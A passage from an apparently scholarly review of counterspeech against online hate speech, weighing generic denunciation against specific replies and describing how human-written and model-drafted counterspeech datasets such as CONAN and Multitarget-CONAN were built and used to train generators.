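| External factors | Explains the stereotype by outside causes | A history of sexism has kept this false idea alive. |
| Broadening | Stresses variety within the group, or what all people share | Women have all sorts of personalities, like any group of people. |
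| General denouncing | Expresses disapproval | That is an inaccurate and needlessly hurtful generalisation. |

To compare the strategies, the researchers picked one common stereotype about each of ten groups and wrote six replies to each, 60 in all. They showed crowd workers a post, the stereotype it implied and the six replies in random order, and asked them to pick the two most convincing replies, in order. Of 110 workers, 95 passed the checks. Broadening was the most frequent first choice and denouncing the least frequent. Counting first and second choices, workers picked alternate qualities, broadening, counterexamples and external factors most often.

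The wording of the replies complicates this apparent defeat for denouncing. In their full versions, all six replies to "women are shallow" call the stereotype inaccurate. Five also give a reason, while the denouncing reply adds that the generalisation is hurtful. A bare "this is unacceptable", which the workers never saw in that set, might have done even worse.

Broadening, the most popular first choice, is nearly a template, since the reply works just as well with any other group in place of "women". Mun and colleagues conclude that people prefer more specific strategies, except for broadening. Alternate groups, which requires the writer to find a suitable comparison, was chosen only half as often as alternate qualities. The study is decent evidence that a reply should give a reason, but much weaker evidence that the reason has to be specific to the post. No worker chose broadening for the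 stereotype about feminists, however.

The instructions may also have biased the result, because they told workers to imagine being a content moderator and fact-checker whose job was to provide corrections, and a denunciation corrects very little. The workers had not written the posts and were not under attack themselves, and nobody asked them to try to rebut the replies.

### Which comments changed someone's mind

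On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a symbol called a delta to comments that succeed. Mun and colleagues gathered 5,191 comments on 1,586 posts that GPT-4 had identified as harmful to a demographic group, and had GPT-4 record which of the six strategies each comment used.

Denouncing appeared in 32.6 per cent of the comments that earned a delta and 36.1 per cent of those that did not. Broadening was more common in the comments that earned a delta, at 68.8 per cent compared with 64.1 per cent. Both differences are larger than chance would easily produce, but they are small. If the two groups of comments were the same size, 47 per cent of the comments with denouncing would have earned a delta, compared with 51 per cent of those without.

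The average comment used 3.56 strategies, so most of the denouncing appeared alongside arguments. The comparison is between arguments with some denouncing and arguments without it, so it can't show how denouncing works alone. The forum also attracts people who have asked to hear the other side. Someone who posts an insult under a news article hasn't asked for that, and may dismiss a careful argument as quickly as a stock phrase.

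### Do models denounce more than people?

Mun and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and Alpaca to answer the same posts. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers trained in 2023 to follow instructions. A second comparison used posts from Multitarget-CONAN, a dataset of hateful posts and short replies for which workers from non-governmental organisations edited a model's drafts. The table gives the main results.

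| Posts from | Replies by | Denouncing | Counterexamples | Strategies per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People (persuasive comments) | 32.6% | 43.6% | 3.56 (all comments) |
| ChangeMyView | Alpaca | 32.3% | 11.4% | 2.30 |
| ChangeMyView | GPT-4 | 55.6% | 31.5% | 4.05 |
| Multitarget-CONAN | People, with machine help | 48.3% | 12.6% | 1.87 |
| Multitarget-CONAN | GPT-4 | 96.9% | – | 4.24 |

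A ChangeMyView post about gay men and commitment shows the contrast. The comment that earned a delta described two close gay friends, both in long-term monogamous relationships, and suggested that the poster might have met most of the gay men he knew in bars, where straight people also go for casual sex. GPT-4 replied that it was important not to generalise, objected to the unsupported figure of 98 per cent and called for "understanding, acceptance, and respect". Its objection to the figure was fair, but much of the rest could be a reply to a post about any group. A personal story does not always work, however. Another commenter wrote that he was gay and had been in a monogamous relationship for 17 years, and he got no delta.

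GPT-4 seems to add denunciations to its arguments more often than it replaces arguments with them, so the headline finding that machines denounce and people give specifics is too simple. On ChangeMyView posts, Alpaca denounced no more often than people did. GPT-4 denounced more, but it also did more of nearly everything else. On Multitarget-CONAN posts, it used all six strategies, including counterexamples, more often than the dataset's own replies did. Denouncing made up about 26 per cent of all the strategies in the dataset's replies and 23 per cent of those in GPT-4's. On ChangeMyView posts, the share was higher for GPT-4 (14 per cent) than for people (9 per cent). Adding a denunciation may still weaken a reply that contains an argument, if readers stop at the first sentence that sounds like a lecture.

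The difference in counterexamples on ChangeMyView is more telling, because GPT-4 used fewer than people did, even though it used more strategies overall. Mun and colleagues suggest that models may have seen too few examples that contradict stereotypes. People on the forum also have the advantage of drawing many of their counterexamples from their own lives, such as "my two closest gay friends," whom a model would have to make up.

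GPT-4 denounced most when the stereotype concerned race or ethnicity, appearance or religion. This fits the conjecture that safety training encourages denouncing, since developers have reason to be most careful with these subjects. Alpaca's lower rate fits it too, but Alpaca was a much weaker model that used most strategies less often, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

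### How reliable the counts are

All these percentages depend on how well GPT-4 recognises each strategy. Three of the researchers checked this by labelling 200 replies by hand, 100 from each collection. GPT-4's worst result among the six strategies was for denouncing, with an F1 of 0.46, averaged over replies with and without it. A program that always answered "no denouncing" would have scored 0.44. GPT-4 did much better on counterexamples, scoring 0.73 against 0.42 for the same kind of program.

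GPT-4's errors probably inflate its counts of denouncing. The trivial program's score implies that the researchers found denouncing in only about a fifth of the 200 replies, while GPT-4 reported it in 34.3 per cent of all the ChangeMyView comments and 48.3 per cent of the Multitarget-CONAN replies.

They also make the comparison between people and models hard to interpret. GPT-4's recall for denouncing, again averaged over replies with and without it, was 0.57, so it was only 14 percentage points more likely to label a reply as denouncing when the reply contained denouncing than when it did not (2 × 0.57 − 1 = 0.14). If GPT-4's error rates had been the same on every kind of text, a collection made up entirely of denunciations would have scored only 14 points higher than a collection with none. The reported gaps between GPT-4 and people are larger, at 23 and 49 points.

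GPT-4 must therefore have labelled its own replies differently from the human ones. Perhaps its denunciations are plainer and easier to spot, or perhaps it labels any appeal to respect as denouncing, and its own replies contain many such appeals. The hand-labelled sample covered the two collections but not the models' replies, so it cannot show which explanation, if either, is right. The small difference between persuasive and unpersuasive comments is just as uncertain, because labels this noisy could hide a large difference or create a small one.

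Two features of the design add to the doubt. Multitarget-CONAN is a poor standard for human writing because a model drafted much of it. The prompt given to GPT-4 was also just "How should I respond to a post that says", followed by the post. Mun and colleagues chose this wording to imitate an inexperienced user, and they recommend testing others. GPT-4 would presumably have supplied more counterexamples if the prompt had asked for one. The results show how two models from 2023 behaved by default, and a generator built more carefully or with a newer model could behave quite differently.

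### The case for denouncing

The objection to denouncing assumes that a hateful post is mainly a claim and that the reply should refute it. Lepoutre uses a different account of the harm, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. On this account, people can take part in public life without fear only if they can count on others to treat them as equals. Public hate speech undermines that assurance and signals to other hateful people that they are not alone. Its targets therefore need a public sign that the hateful speaker is isolated.

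Lepoutre's example is a 2015 exchange in the French Senate. David Rachline, a senator from the far-right Front National, criticised the justice minister, Christiane Taubira, for advocating humane treatment of criminals. Taubira replied to his points and then denounced his party as one that always looks for scapegoats. Most of the Senate stood to applaud. Lepoutre thinks her reply did more than a ban could have, because it showed how isolated Rachline's views were.

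This defence depends heavily on who is speaking. Lepoutre is thinking mainly of ministers and other officials, who can credibly speak for society. He doubts that members of a targeted minority can restore the assurance by themselves, because answering "No, we are not unwanted" does little good when somebody has told them that they are. An anonymous account that posts automatic replies has no obvious authority either, though a platform's official account would have more. The #iamhere groups can make up for some of the missing authority with numbers, because the likes under a comment show that other people share its view. A program could fake those numbers with many accounts, but anyone who noticed would have a good reason to dismiss all of the accounts.

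Denouncing can also help before the next hateful post appears. If a head of state has declared racism unwelcome, a person who then makes a racist speech "marks himself as a minority voice" (Lepoutre 2019, *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?*). Repetition is no disadvantage here, because a norm probably becomes clearer when people hear it often and in similar words.

### Answering a claim can keep it alive

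Denouncing also has the advantage that it doesn't have to repeat the stereotype. Lepoutre builds on work by the philosophers Mary Kate McGowan and Robert Simpson, who argue that it is easier to draw attention to an idea than away from it. If a public figure calls some group lazy parasites, the answer "They are not lazy parasites" links the group with parasites again and confirms that its character is a topic for debate. Lepoutre calls this negative counterspeech. He prefers positive counterspeech, which presents a true picture that is incompatible with the false one, without mentioning the false one. For example, Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech describes racial equality without going through racist stereotypes to deny them.

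The experiments Lepoutre cites in support are about misinformation, not hatred. In one, people were more willing to give up a false report about the cause of a fire when they received another explanation than when they only heard that the report was false. It seems reasonable to expect a similar effect with stereotypes, but people's beliefs about immigrants are probably more tied to their loyalties than their beliefs about a fire.

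On this view, a general denunciation avoids the mistake of negative counterspeech but doesn't offer a true picture. The "alternate qualities" strategy is the closest of the six to what Lepoutre recommends.

Rachel Fraser's *How to talk back* (2023) disputes the explanation and part of the advice. She points out that drawing attention to a stereotype can't be the whole problem, because a sarcastic reply can do that and still work. In her example, a man says that women are submissive, and a colleague answers, "You're right! Women are so submissive. My wife does whatever I tell her". The reply repeats the stereotype but makes it look ridiculous.

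Fraser's alternative is to ask which question a reply treats as open. "Women are not submissive" accepts that the question is whether women are submissive. The sarcastic answer asks instead why anyone would be stupid enough to think so, which puts the speaker's standing in doubt rather than women's. Positive counterspeech falls in between. If someone calls a group parasites and the reply is that its members support the health service, the discussion is still about what the group is like and whether it contributes. Fraser would rather talk about how treasured the health service is and mention in passing how heavily it depends on the group. Lepoutre responds to the criticism about attention in *Discursive optimism defended* (2023).

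Fraser does not discuss general denouncing, but her argument can be extended to it. "This is racist" also turns the conversation from the group to the speaker. The author can then dispute only the replier's right to object, which looked like a weakness earlier but is a success by this argument, because nobody is debating the worth of immigrants any more. Still, a bystander who wonders whether immigrants take more than they contribute will get no answer, and may suspect that there isn't one. Members of the group, however, may not want strangers to weigh up their contribution in public, even if the verdict is favourable. People who disagree about denouncing are therefore partly disagreeing about which of these readers matters more.

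Some posts contain nothing to refute. Lepoutre gives the example of "Get out of this country!", which is an order and so neither true nor false. A counter-narrative would first have to guess at a claim behind it. Denouncing also needs no contested facts. A program that sends "You don't speak for the rest of us" cannot invent a statistic, which the models tested by Lisker and colleagues sometimes did.

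### How people respond to real replies

Looking at the responses denouncing gets would be the most direct way to find out whether it is easy to dismiss. Several studies have examined what follows counterspeech on social media, but none of them separated denouncing from specific answers.

The closest evidence comes from a study by Yu and colleagues. Trained assistants sorted replies to 1,065 hateful Reddit comments by whether the replies disagreed and, if so, whether they targeted the commenter or the content. They found 503 replies that targeted the commenter, half of them insults, and 1,002 that targeted the content. Replies targeting the commenter led to fewer civil comments later in the conversation, but the two kinds did not differ significantly in the number of uncivil comments that followed.

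Replies that supported their disagreement with evidence or an argument drew more uncivil comments than other replies did. They also drew more discussion overall, so some of the extra incivility may reflect longer conversations. This scheme has no separate category for denouncing. "You are being racist" would count as an accusation, and an unexplained "This is racist" would count as a claim. Yu and colleagues do not report separate outcomes for either.

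Albanyan and colleagues studied 2,621 responses to counterspeech on Twitter, from any user, not only the original author. Just over half (51 per cent) disagreed with the counterspeech. Of those, 40 per cent supported the hateful tweet and 24 per cent attacked the counterspeaker, so about 12 per cent of all responses were attacks. Longer counterspeech drew fewer of these attacks. That may count slightly against short stock phrases, but length is a poor measure of specificity, since chat models write long, vague replies. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict attacks from the counterspeech alone, and it did hardly better than always predicting no attack. Who reads a reply may matter more than how it is worded, although a better classifier might have found a pattern.

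*Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people who posted hateful comments on Reddit came back to the conversation after counterspeech. It used classifiers to find 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counterspeech from between 2019 and 2021. The hateful commenter did not return in 33 per cent of cases, returned with another hateful comment in 20 per cent, and returned without one in 47 per cent. Commenters were more likely to return when the counterspeech had more negative words or more words such as "you". Among those who returned, words of respect in the counterspeech were associated with non-hateful comments, and exclamations and aggressive words with hateful ones.

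One result does not fit well with the case for specific answers. Words about causes, which people need to explain anything, were more common in counterspeech that was followed by a hateful return. But the researchers counted words from fixed lists, a method that scores "everyone deserves respect" and a respectful explanation of tax policy much the same. The associations also do not show that the wording caused the response. People probably choose their words to suit the author they are answering, and an author who was already aggressive will tend to attract aggressive replies.

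The outcomes are also a poor measure of dismissal. An author who returns to write "nice copy and paste" has dismissed the reply, but Song and colleagues would count this as a non-hateful return. One way a stock reply is supposed to fail is by being ignored, and ignored replies are largely missing from the data. Only 22,030 of the 76,009 replies first collected had any further response, and the researchers left out the rest because a conversation can end for many unrelated reasons.

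*Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits* (2024) instead measures whether people leave a hateful community, which a hostile reply could cause without winning any argument. In a field experiment by Baer and colleagues, the results even favoured a generic warning, which suggests that a reply can change what people post even if it is useless as an argument.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how easy a denunciation is to counter. Researchers could write a denunciation and a specific answer to each of a set of posts, matched for length and politeness, and show one or the other to people who share the post author's view. They could record whether these participants rebut, mock or ignore the reply and how long they take, then ask undecided readers whether the response dealt with the reply. They would also need to ask participants who ignored a reply why they did so, since they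 may have had no answer or seen no need for one.

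## Collecting responses written by people

A generator that learns from examples can learn to write specific replies only if the examples are specific. Collectors have used four sources: crowd workers, trained staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), ordinary users, whose replies are copied from a platform, and language models, whose drafts people correct. The source largely determines how many replies there are, what they sound like and who takes the risks.

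### Crowd workers

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) described one of the largest collections, which they had made themselves, in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*. They searched ten Reddit forums and every Gab post from October 2018 for words on a list of hateful terms, then rebuilt the conversation around each hit. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, received five conversations at a time. The workers marked any hateful comments and, if they found some, wrote a reply of up to 140 characters that could "probably hold it back". Three workers handled each conversation. Song and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used the collection when they compared models with paid writers.

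Workers wrote 10,243 replies to Reddit conversations and 31,487 to Gab conversations, all in English. One Reddit conversation began with a schoolboy's detention for supporting a political party and ended with an insult to Jews. One worker answered, "Use of this language is not tolerated and it is uncalled for." Another suggested that the poster do some research on the Holocaust, a reply that fits a post about Jews better than a post about women.

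The collection's main fault is repetition. Without duplicates, 7,641 Reddit replies and 21,747 Gab replies remain, so between a quarter and a third of the total are copies. Qian and colleagues also noticed that workers kept using a few approaches. They picked out the offensive word and asked the author to stop using it, or named the category of hate, such as "homophobic", and called it unacceptable. Some began with sympathy, as in "I understand your frustration, but", and then objected to the wording. Others suggested what the author should do, usually research.

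### Staff of non-governmental organisations

Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) built their dataset, *CONAN*, with people who already answered hatred as part of their work at three organisations in Britain, France and Italy. For each language, two trainers wrote around 50 short texts typical of hatred against Muslims. Groups of about 20 operators, the staff who write the organisations' replies, then sat together for roughly three hours and wrote up to five replies to each text. They followed their organisations' usual guidelines, which include using credible evidence and a calm tone. On a second form, they wrote both the hateful texts and the replies.

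At least 111 operators wrote 4,078 replies in nine sessions, and each reply took about eight minutes. One operator answered the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist with "Every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist ... What's your point?" Presenting facts was the most common strategy in all three languages, accounting for 37 to 47 per cent of the labels, compared with 13 to 19 per cent for denouncing.

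One of the team's checks resembles the swap check described earlier. Three raters judged 85 per cent of the original replies to be clearly tied to the post above them, but only 4 per cent when the researchers substituted a reply to some other post. All the posts attacked Muslims, so a reply could not do well merely by naming the group. The test used only 20 original pairs and 50 swapped ones, but it is direct evidence that these replies depend on the posts they answer.

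CONAN's faults are mostly gaps in coverage. It deals with one kind of hatred, and its posts are tidier than real ones because trainers wrote them as typical cases. The French part has only 50 posts, with an average of 34 replies each. CONAN's advertised size of 15,024 pairs is also misleading, because the team reached it by paraphrasing every post twice and translating the French and Italian pairs into English, which added no new replies.

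Even good replies may not suit everyone who has to send them. In a test with 230 pairs, raters said they would use 47 per cent of the replies by writers of their own gender and 32 per cent of those by other writers, although all the writers had followed the same guidelines.

### Replies found on platforms

Replies copied from a platform are real posts by people who had their own reasons to answer. Mathew and colleagues (2019) gathered comments under hateful YouTube videos, and Bonaldi counts 6,898 pieces of counterspeech among the 13,924 comments in their set. But real users don't follow guidelines, and in an earlier Twitter collection by the same group, one reply told the original poster that he belonged in hell.

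Good replies are also rare. For *DisCGen*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) took comments from 14 Reddit forums over six months in 2021 and kept those that had replies and that a classifier labelled hateful. Two annotators with a background in linguistics read 3,500 pairs of comments and found 152 (about 4 per cent) in which a constructive reply answered a hateful comment. The researchers trained a second classifier on these and ran it over 7,000 more pairs. It selected 360, of which 98 (27 per cent) were good. The later pairs probably resemble the earlier ones, because the classifier that selected them was trained on those. The final set has 250 pairs, all in English.

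The annotators then reworded replies to remove profanity and references to the writer. Removing these references makes sense for a program, which has no personal experiences to describe, but it makes the replies less specific.

Found replies can also disappear. Platform rules often allow researchers to share only posts' ID numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to download it again. When Chung and colleagues wrote about the Twitter collection, it had already lost more than 60 per cent of its pairs to deletion.

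### Why paid writers fall into templates

Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) compared the three kinds of human writer in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*. They labelled 100 random replies from each of the crowd workers' set, CONAN and the Twitter collection. They also computed repetition rates over 1,000-word stretches, which makes collections of different sizes easier to compare.

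| Writers | Only denouncing | Denouncing plus something else | Hostile | Other | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 76% | 10% | 0% | 14% | 4.83 |
| NGO staff | 10% | 9% | 0% | 81% | 2.72 |
| Twitter users | 16% | 0% | 50% | 34% | 3.16 |

The researchers removed exact duplicates before calculating the crowd workers' repetition rate, which would otherwise have been higher still. Even the workers' arguments were mostly simple ones, such as "All religions deserve tolerance".

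The workers saw whole conversations, and for Reddit also the title and text of the submission that had started them, so they had more to answer than an isolated insult. The instructions also warned against replies as general as "Please do not say that". Other parts of the task are therefore more likely than a lack of context to explain the generic replies.

Payment by the item gives workers one reason to use stock sentences, since a stock sentence earns as much as a researched answer and takes a fraction of the time. The 926 workers wrote an average of about 45 replies each, which would have taken six hours at the NGO operators' pace of eight minutes per reply. The published procedure also included nothing to stop workers from reusing a sentence. The rule against general replies depended on somebody judging each reply, and a sentence about unacceptable language looks reasonable unless the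 reader has already seen it many times.

The choice of posts probably matters too. Qian and colleagues found their conversations by searching for hateful words, so many of the posts contained little besides a slur. "Please don't use that word" is a natural answer to such a post. Asking people to hold back the hate in 140 characters also encourages them to write like moderators. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which harms the responses most.

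### Tasks that push for variety

Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) tried to keep crowd workers from writing templated replies. Their English dataset, *CROWDCOUNTER*, has 3,425 pairs of posts and replies according to the paper's summary and 3,435 according to its tables. They took real posts from Gab and dropped those with fewer than ten words besides slurs, reasoning that template-based denouncing can easily answer them. Each remaining post went to three workers, who were each assigned a different type of reply: a warning of consequences, shaming, empathy, humour, pointing out a contradiction, or a question.

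The website rejected replies that had five words or fewer or contained grammatical errors. It also made workers rewrite any reply that meant nearly the same thing as one that had already come up more than ten times. An expert screened applicants with a trial task. Of 194 people, 91 qualified, and 44 of those went on to write replies.

The replies scored 0.85 for diversity, against just over 0.7 for the older Gab and Reddit sets. They were also longer, and a classifier scored them higher as counter-arguments, at 0.55 compared with 0.47 and 0.44. The design as a whole seems to work, but the posts, workers and instructions all changed together, so the improvement does not show that the check for repeats achieved much. The check was lenient, since a worker could use a template ten times before it counted as frequent, and could then get past the check with a moderate rewording.

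Replies of different types can still be generic. Warnings (980 replies) and shaming (803) are easy to reuse under other posts. The instructions also ruled out factual replies, following Benesch and colleagues' advice against fact-checking, so the set gives a generator few training examples of the counter-narratives that NGO staff write most.

The IntentCONAN datasets add variety by collecting several kinds of reply to the same post. The first version, from 2023, averaged two replies per post, and many of its denunciations and questions were very short. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*. Their version has 3,488 English posts with four replies each: one informative, one positive, one question and one denunciation. They dropped humour because it tended to be vague or offensive.

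This structure lets researchers studying denouncing compare a denunciation with an informative answer to the same post. A generator can also learn to respond differently to requests for information and requests to denounce. The revision raised the average length from 26 to 41 tokens, which Hengle and colleagues treat as a sign of quality, though long replies can still be vague. Saha and colleagues could not find the first version of the data at the published address and received no reply to their emails.

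### Letting a model write the first draft

Each reply takes eight minutes of an expert's time. Tekiroğlu and colleagues tried to reduce this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on CONAN and having it write 2,700 new pairs of hateful posts and replies. Five NGO operators then accepted, edited or discarded a sample of the pairs. Some went directly to the operators. Others first had to pass screening, either by a classifier or by two non-experts, who scored each reply from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good).

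| What the operators received | Operator's time per finished pair | Drafts kept by operators | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts (CONAN) | 480 seconds | – | 2.72 |
| Unfiltered drafts | 76 seconds | 45% | 3.56 |
| Drafts that both non-experts scored 1 or more | 72 seconds | 54% | 4.31 |
| Drafts that the classifier passed | 68 seconds | 63% | 4.48 |
| Drafts that both non-experts scored 2 or more | 49 seconds | 72% | 5.70 |

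Most of the time saved came from having a draft at all. Strict filtering saved another 27 seconds but made the replies much more repetitive, because non-experts agreed most readily on lines such as "This is not true" and "How can you say this about an entire faith?" People with different tastes may disagree about a daring reply but have little reason to reject a bland one. Versions of the classifier tuned for very high precision also favoured generic replies, such as "Evidence please?"

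The strict filter also took more time than it saved. Non-experts needed over 700 seconds to find one pair that passed. With the operator's 49 seconds added, the total is over 12 minutes, while an operator needed eight minutes to write a reply from scratch. The non-experts' time presumably costs less, however.

### Generate, filter, edit, retrain

Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a loop in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*. They began with 880 pairs written by 20 experts from two NGOs, covering hatred of several groups, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. The model generated new pairs, and three reviewers discarded unusable ones, corrected those that were easy to fix and checked any factual claims. When the reviewers had accepted about 500 pairs, the researchers added these to the training data, fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all of it and repeated the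 process.

In a typical correction, GPT-2 had replied to the claim that men are smarter than women by saying it was time women had a chance to prove their intelligence. This reply more or less accepts the claim, so the reviewer added "This is not true" at the start and said it was sad that women still had to prove their intelligence.

The table follows four rounds of this loop. Editing effort is roughly the number of edits per word, so 0.5 means one edit for every two words. Novelty compares a text with the most similar one in the earlier data:

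novelty = 1 − (words the two texts share ÷ different words in both together)

"This language is hurtful" and "This language is not acceptable" have six distinct words in total and share three of them, so the novelty of either would be 0.5. The last three columns cover only the replies, without the hateful posts.

| Round | Pairs accepted unchanged | Pairs accepted after editing | Editing effort | Novelty | Repetition rate |
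|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 35.8% | 0.53 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 47.1% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.1% | 0.31 | 0.74 | 5.7 |

The reviewers' work became easier while the replies became more alike. By the fourth round, the repetition rate was higher than the crowd workers' 4.83, though the two rates were calculated slightly differently. The reviewers said that the pairs they accepted unchanged were often stereotyped, with replies like "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Because such replies needed no correction, they went back into the training data, and the next model wrote more of them. The hateful posts lost variety even faster, and more than half of the fourth round's pairs concerned Muslims.

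The researchers then stopped repeating the loop and tried four variations from the same starting point. One gave GPT-2 statements drawn from real social media posts to answer, another specified the group under attack, a third first trained it on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from the debating site Kialo, and the last combined all three. The repetition rate of the replies fell to between 4.1 and 4.5 and the balance between groups improved, but novelty hardly changed. Reviewers had to edit a little more and accepted fewer pairs unchanged.

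A version of the model trained only on arguments from the debate site Kialo answered a call for violence against Jews by suggesting that Jews could convert to another religion. The reply offered an alternative to violence, as a debater might, but expressed none of the values that make a reply counterspeech.

### How much of the result is human writing

The finished dataset, Multitarget-CONAN, has 5,003 English pairs, and its makers call it expert-based. NGO experts wrote the 880 starting pairs, about 18 per cent of the total, and GPT-2 drafted the rest. Student interns reviewed and corrected GPT-2's drafts after two weeks of training, which included a practice session that they discussed with an NGO operator.

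Judging by the acceptance rates, the reviewers left around 350 of the pairs exactly as GPT-2 wrote them. Fanton and colleagues also found that the reviewers supplied about 26 per cent of the vocabulary in the first round and 21 per cent in the fourth. The reviewers had instructions to change as little as possible, so these figures reflect the task more than their ability.

People approved the replies and corrected many of them, but most were not written by people in the way CONAN's were. When researchers use these replies as reference responses, the human texts with which they compare generated ones, a new model may score well partly because its output resembles an older model's.

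The same group applied the method to whole conversations in DIALOCONAN. According to Bonaldi, two NGO operators with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 fictional dialogues of four to eight turns between a hateful user and an operator. The researchers then tried 19 ways of producing more. They joined existing pairs into dialogues, paraphrased the replies, or had a model write everything. Reviewers then corrected the results.

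Models trained only on the 222 dialogues did badly, and reviewers deleted between 50 and 85 per cent of their turns. Randomly joining pairs about the same group worked surprisingly well. Reviewers deleted 12 per cent of the turns and moved 21 per cent, and the rest needed only light editing. This may be because many posts and replies were general enough to fit almost anywhere. The final set has just over 3,000 dialogues, and *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (2022) says that it may not match what skilled operators would have written by themselves.

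### Other languages and cultures

Most of this work is in English. Of the 20 datasets up to December 2023 that Bonaldi lists, 15 are only in English. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes a set of 2,384 items in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish that pairs each post and reply with background knowledge. ParsCN added human-written replies in Persian in 2026.

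Translating a dataset takes less work than collecting new responses in another language, but it carries over the original's targets and arguments. A French reply about secularism and the veil, for example, makes sense in a country where people publicly argue about that subject. Translating CONAN also would not add coverage of caste-based hatred, which the survey reports as one of the subjects of another dataset.

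Bennie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *PANDA*, a Mandarin dataset, with very little human writing. They took posts from three public collections of Chinese hate speech and used Llama 3.1 to select 2,974 that looked hateful and were reasonably long. Several language models wrote replies, and JudgeLM, an LLM judge, scored them. The program then added random Chinese words to the better replies, fed them back to the models for new versions and repeated the process, occasionally keeping a worse reply to stop the search from getting stuck. Finally, JudgeLM compared the four best replies to each post in pairs in a tournament.

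Four annotators were to pick the best reply to each of 2,974 posts and edit it if they wished. After several hours they had finished 785. Their checks showed that only 41 per cent of these posts were hate speech, while 31 per cent were counterspeech and the rest were neither. About 320 hateful posts therefore have a reply that a person has approved, although the project describes its output as roughly 12,000 pairs.

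The annotators and JudgeLM also disagreed about the replies. One post mocked a Russian woman who taught English in China for her poor English and her black boyfriend. The annotators preferred a reply that said the race of someone's partner is no reason to criticise them. JudgeLM preferred one that retold the woman's story as an inspiring tale of hard work and credited her with community activities that the post never mentioned.

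Bennie and colleagues conclude that JudgeLM is biased against human choices because it gave them an average rank significantly worse than 1.5. But with four candidates, random ranking would give the annotators' choice an average rank of 2.5, so this result doesn't establish a preference for machine text. JudgeLM's rankings did often differ from the annotators' choices, which is reason enough not to let it choose the data alone. The annotators were also a narrow group of four Han Chinese women from two provinces.

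### Risks for writers and users

People who write counterspeech have to read hate speech, and some also have to write it. In a pilot for CONAN, operators became too tired to write useful replies after three hours, so the researchers limited sessions to that length. Fanton and colleagues told their reviewers to work no more than two or three hours a day and to take regular breaks, and met them every week to ask about distress. Qian and colleagues warned their crowd workers about the content and let them quit at any time. But being able to quit gives little protection to someone who needs the money. Saha and colleagues paid 20 cents for a trial of ten posts and a dollar for each completed task afterwards.

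People whose replies are collected online usually haven't agreed to appear in a dataset, and anyone can search for the text of a reply and find the account behind it. Bonaldi points out that this could expose NGO operators, who often work undercover, to attack. CONAN used invented posts and anonymous forms for this reason. Tonini and colleagues instead obtained consent from Amnesty International activists before publishing their real replies in 2024. Sharing only the replies' identification numbers lets users remove a reply from the dataset by deleting it, but these deletions make experiments impossible to repeat.

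Facts in the replies go out of date. In one pair from Multitarget-CONAN, GPT-2 wrote that hate crimes had fallen since 2014, and a reviewer corrected this to say they had almost doubled. The correction was appropriate in 2021, but a model trained on the pair in 2026 may still produce the sentence without indicating when or where it was true.

In new crowd work, a worker can also paste a post into a chat model and submit the answer. CrowdCounter's automatic checks would not catch this, since the pasted reply would be grammatical, long enough and worded a little differently each time. It is unknown how often this happens in counterspeech collection. The replies that Qian and colleagues published in 2019 predate ChatGPT, so the templates in them came from people.

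### Checking a dataset before using it

- **Size.** Count the distinct replies. Leave out duplicates, translations and pairs that differ only in a paraphrased post.
- **Authorship.** Find out who wrote the first draft, who edited it and how many drafts went through unchanged. For crowd work since late 2022, look for any check against pasted model output.
- **Posts.** See how the collector chose them. A keyword search yields many slurs, and a classifier may let in posts that aren't hateful.
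- **Specificity.** Run the swap check on about 50 replies.
- **Coverage.** Check which groups, countries and strategies are missing, and whether native speakers wrote the replies or somebody translated them.
- **Facts.** Search for years, percentages and words such as "recently", then verify or remove what turns up.
- **People.** Look for the writers' pay, their working limits and, for found replies, their consent.

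## Training a generator on human-written responses

To fine-tune a model on human replies, developers arrange the data as pairs of a post and a reply, set some pairs aside for testing, train the model to predict the replies, and choose a decoding rule. A careless choice at any step can lead the model to produce stock replies, or keep developers from noticing them, even when the dataset is good.

### Splitting the data

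Developers commonly train on about 80 per cent of the pairs, use 10 per cent to decide when to stop training, and keep the last 10 per cent for the final test. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, divided Multitarget-CONAN this way, into parts of 4,003, 500 and 500 pairs, and made sure no post appeared in more than one part.

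Many posts have several replies, so shuffling the pairs at random would put some posts in both the training and test sets. A model could then score well by repeating replies it had memorised. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, count only 3,718 different posts in Multitarget-CONAN's 5,003 pairs, and 408 in the 3,864 English pairs of CONAN. CONAN's makers also paraphrased every post, and a check for identical text would miss the paraphrases, so all versions of a post have to stay in the same set.

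In the hardest test, Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained GPT-2 five times, each time leaving out one of five target groups (Muslims, migrants, women, LGBT+ people and Jews), and tested it on 600 posts about the missing group. The replies contained more new wording than before but had much less in common with the human ones. They were closest to the human replies when the missing group was Muslims or women. The researchers attribute this to related groups that remained in the training data, with Jews as another religious group related to Muslims, and LGBT+ people as another group defined by gender or sexuality related to women. A developer therefore can't assume that a generator trained on examples about religion and gender will respond well to hatred of disabled people.

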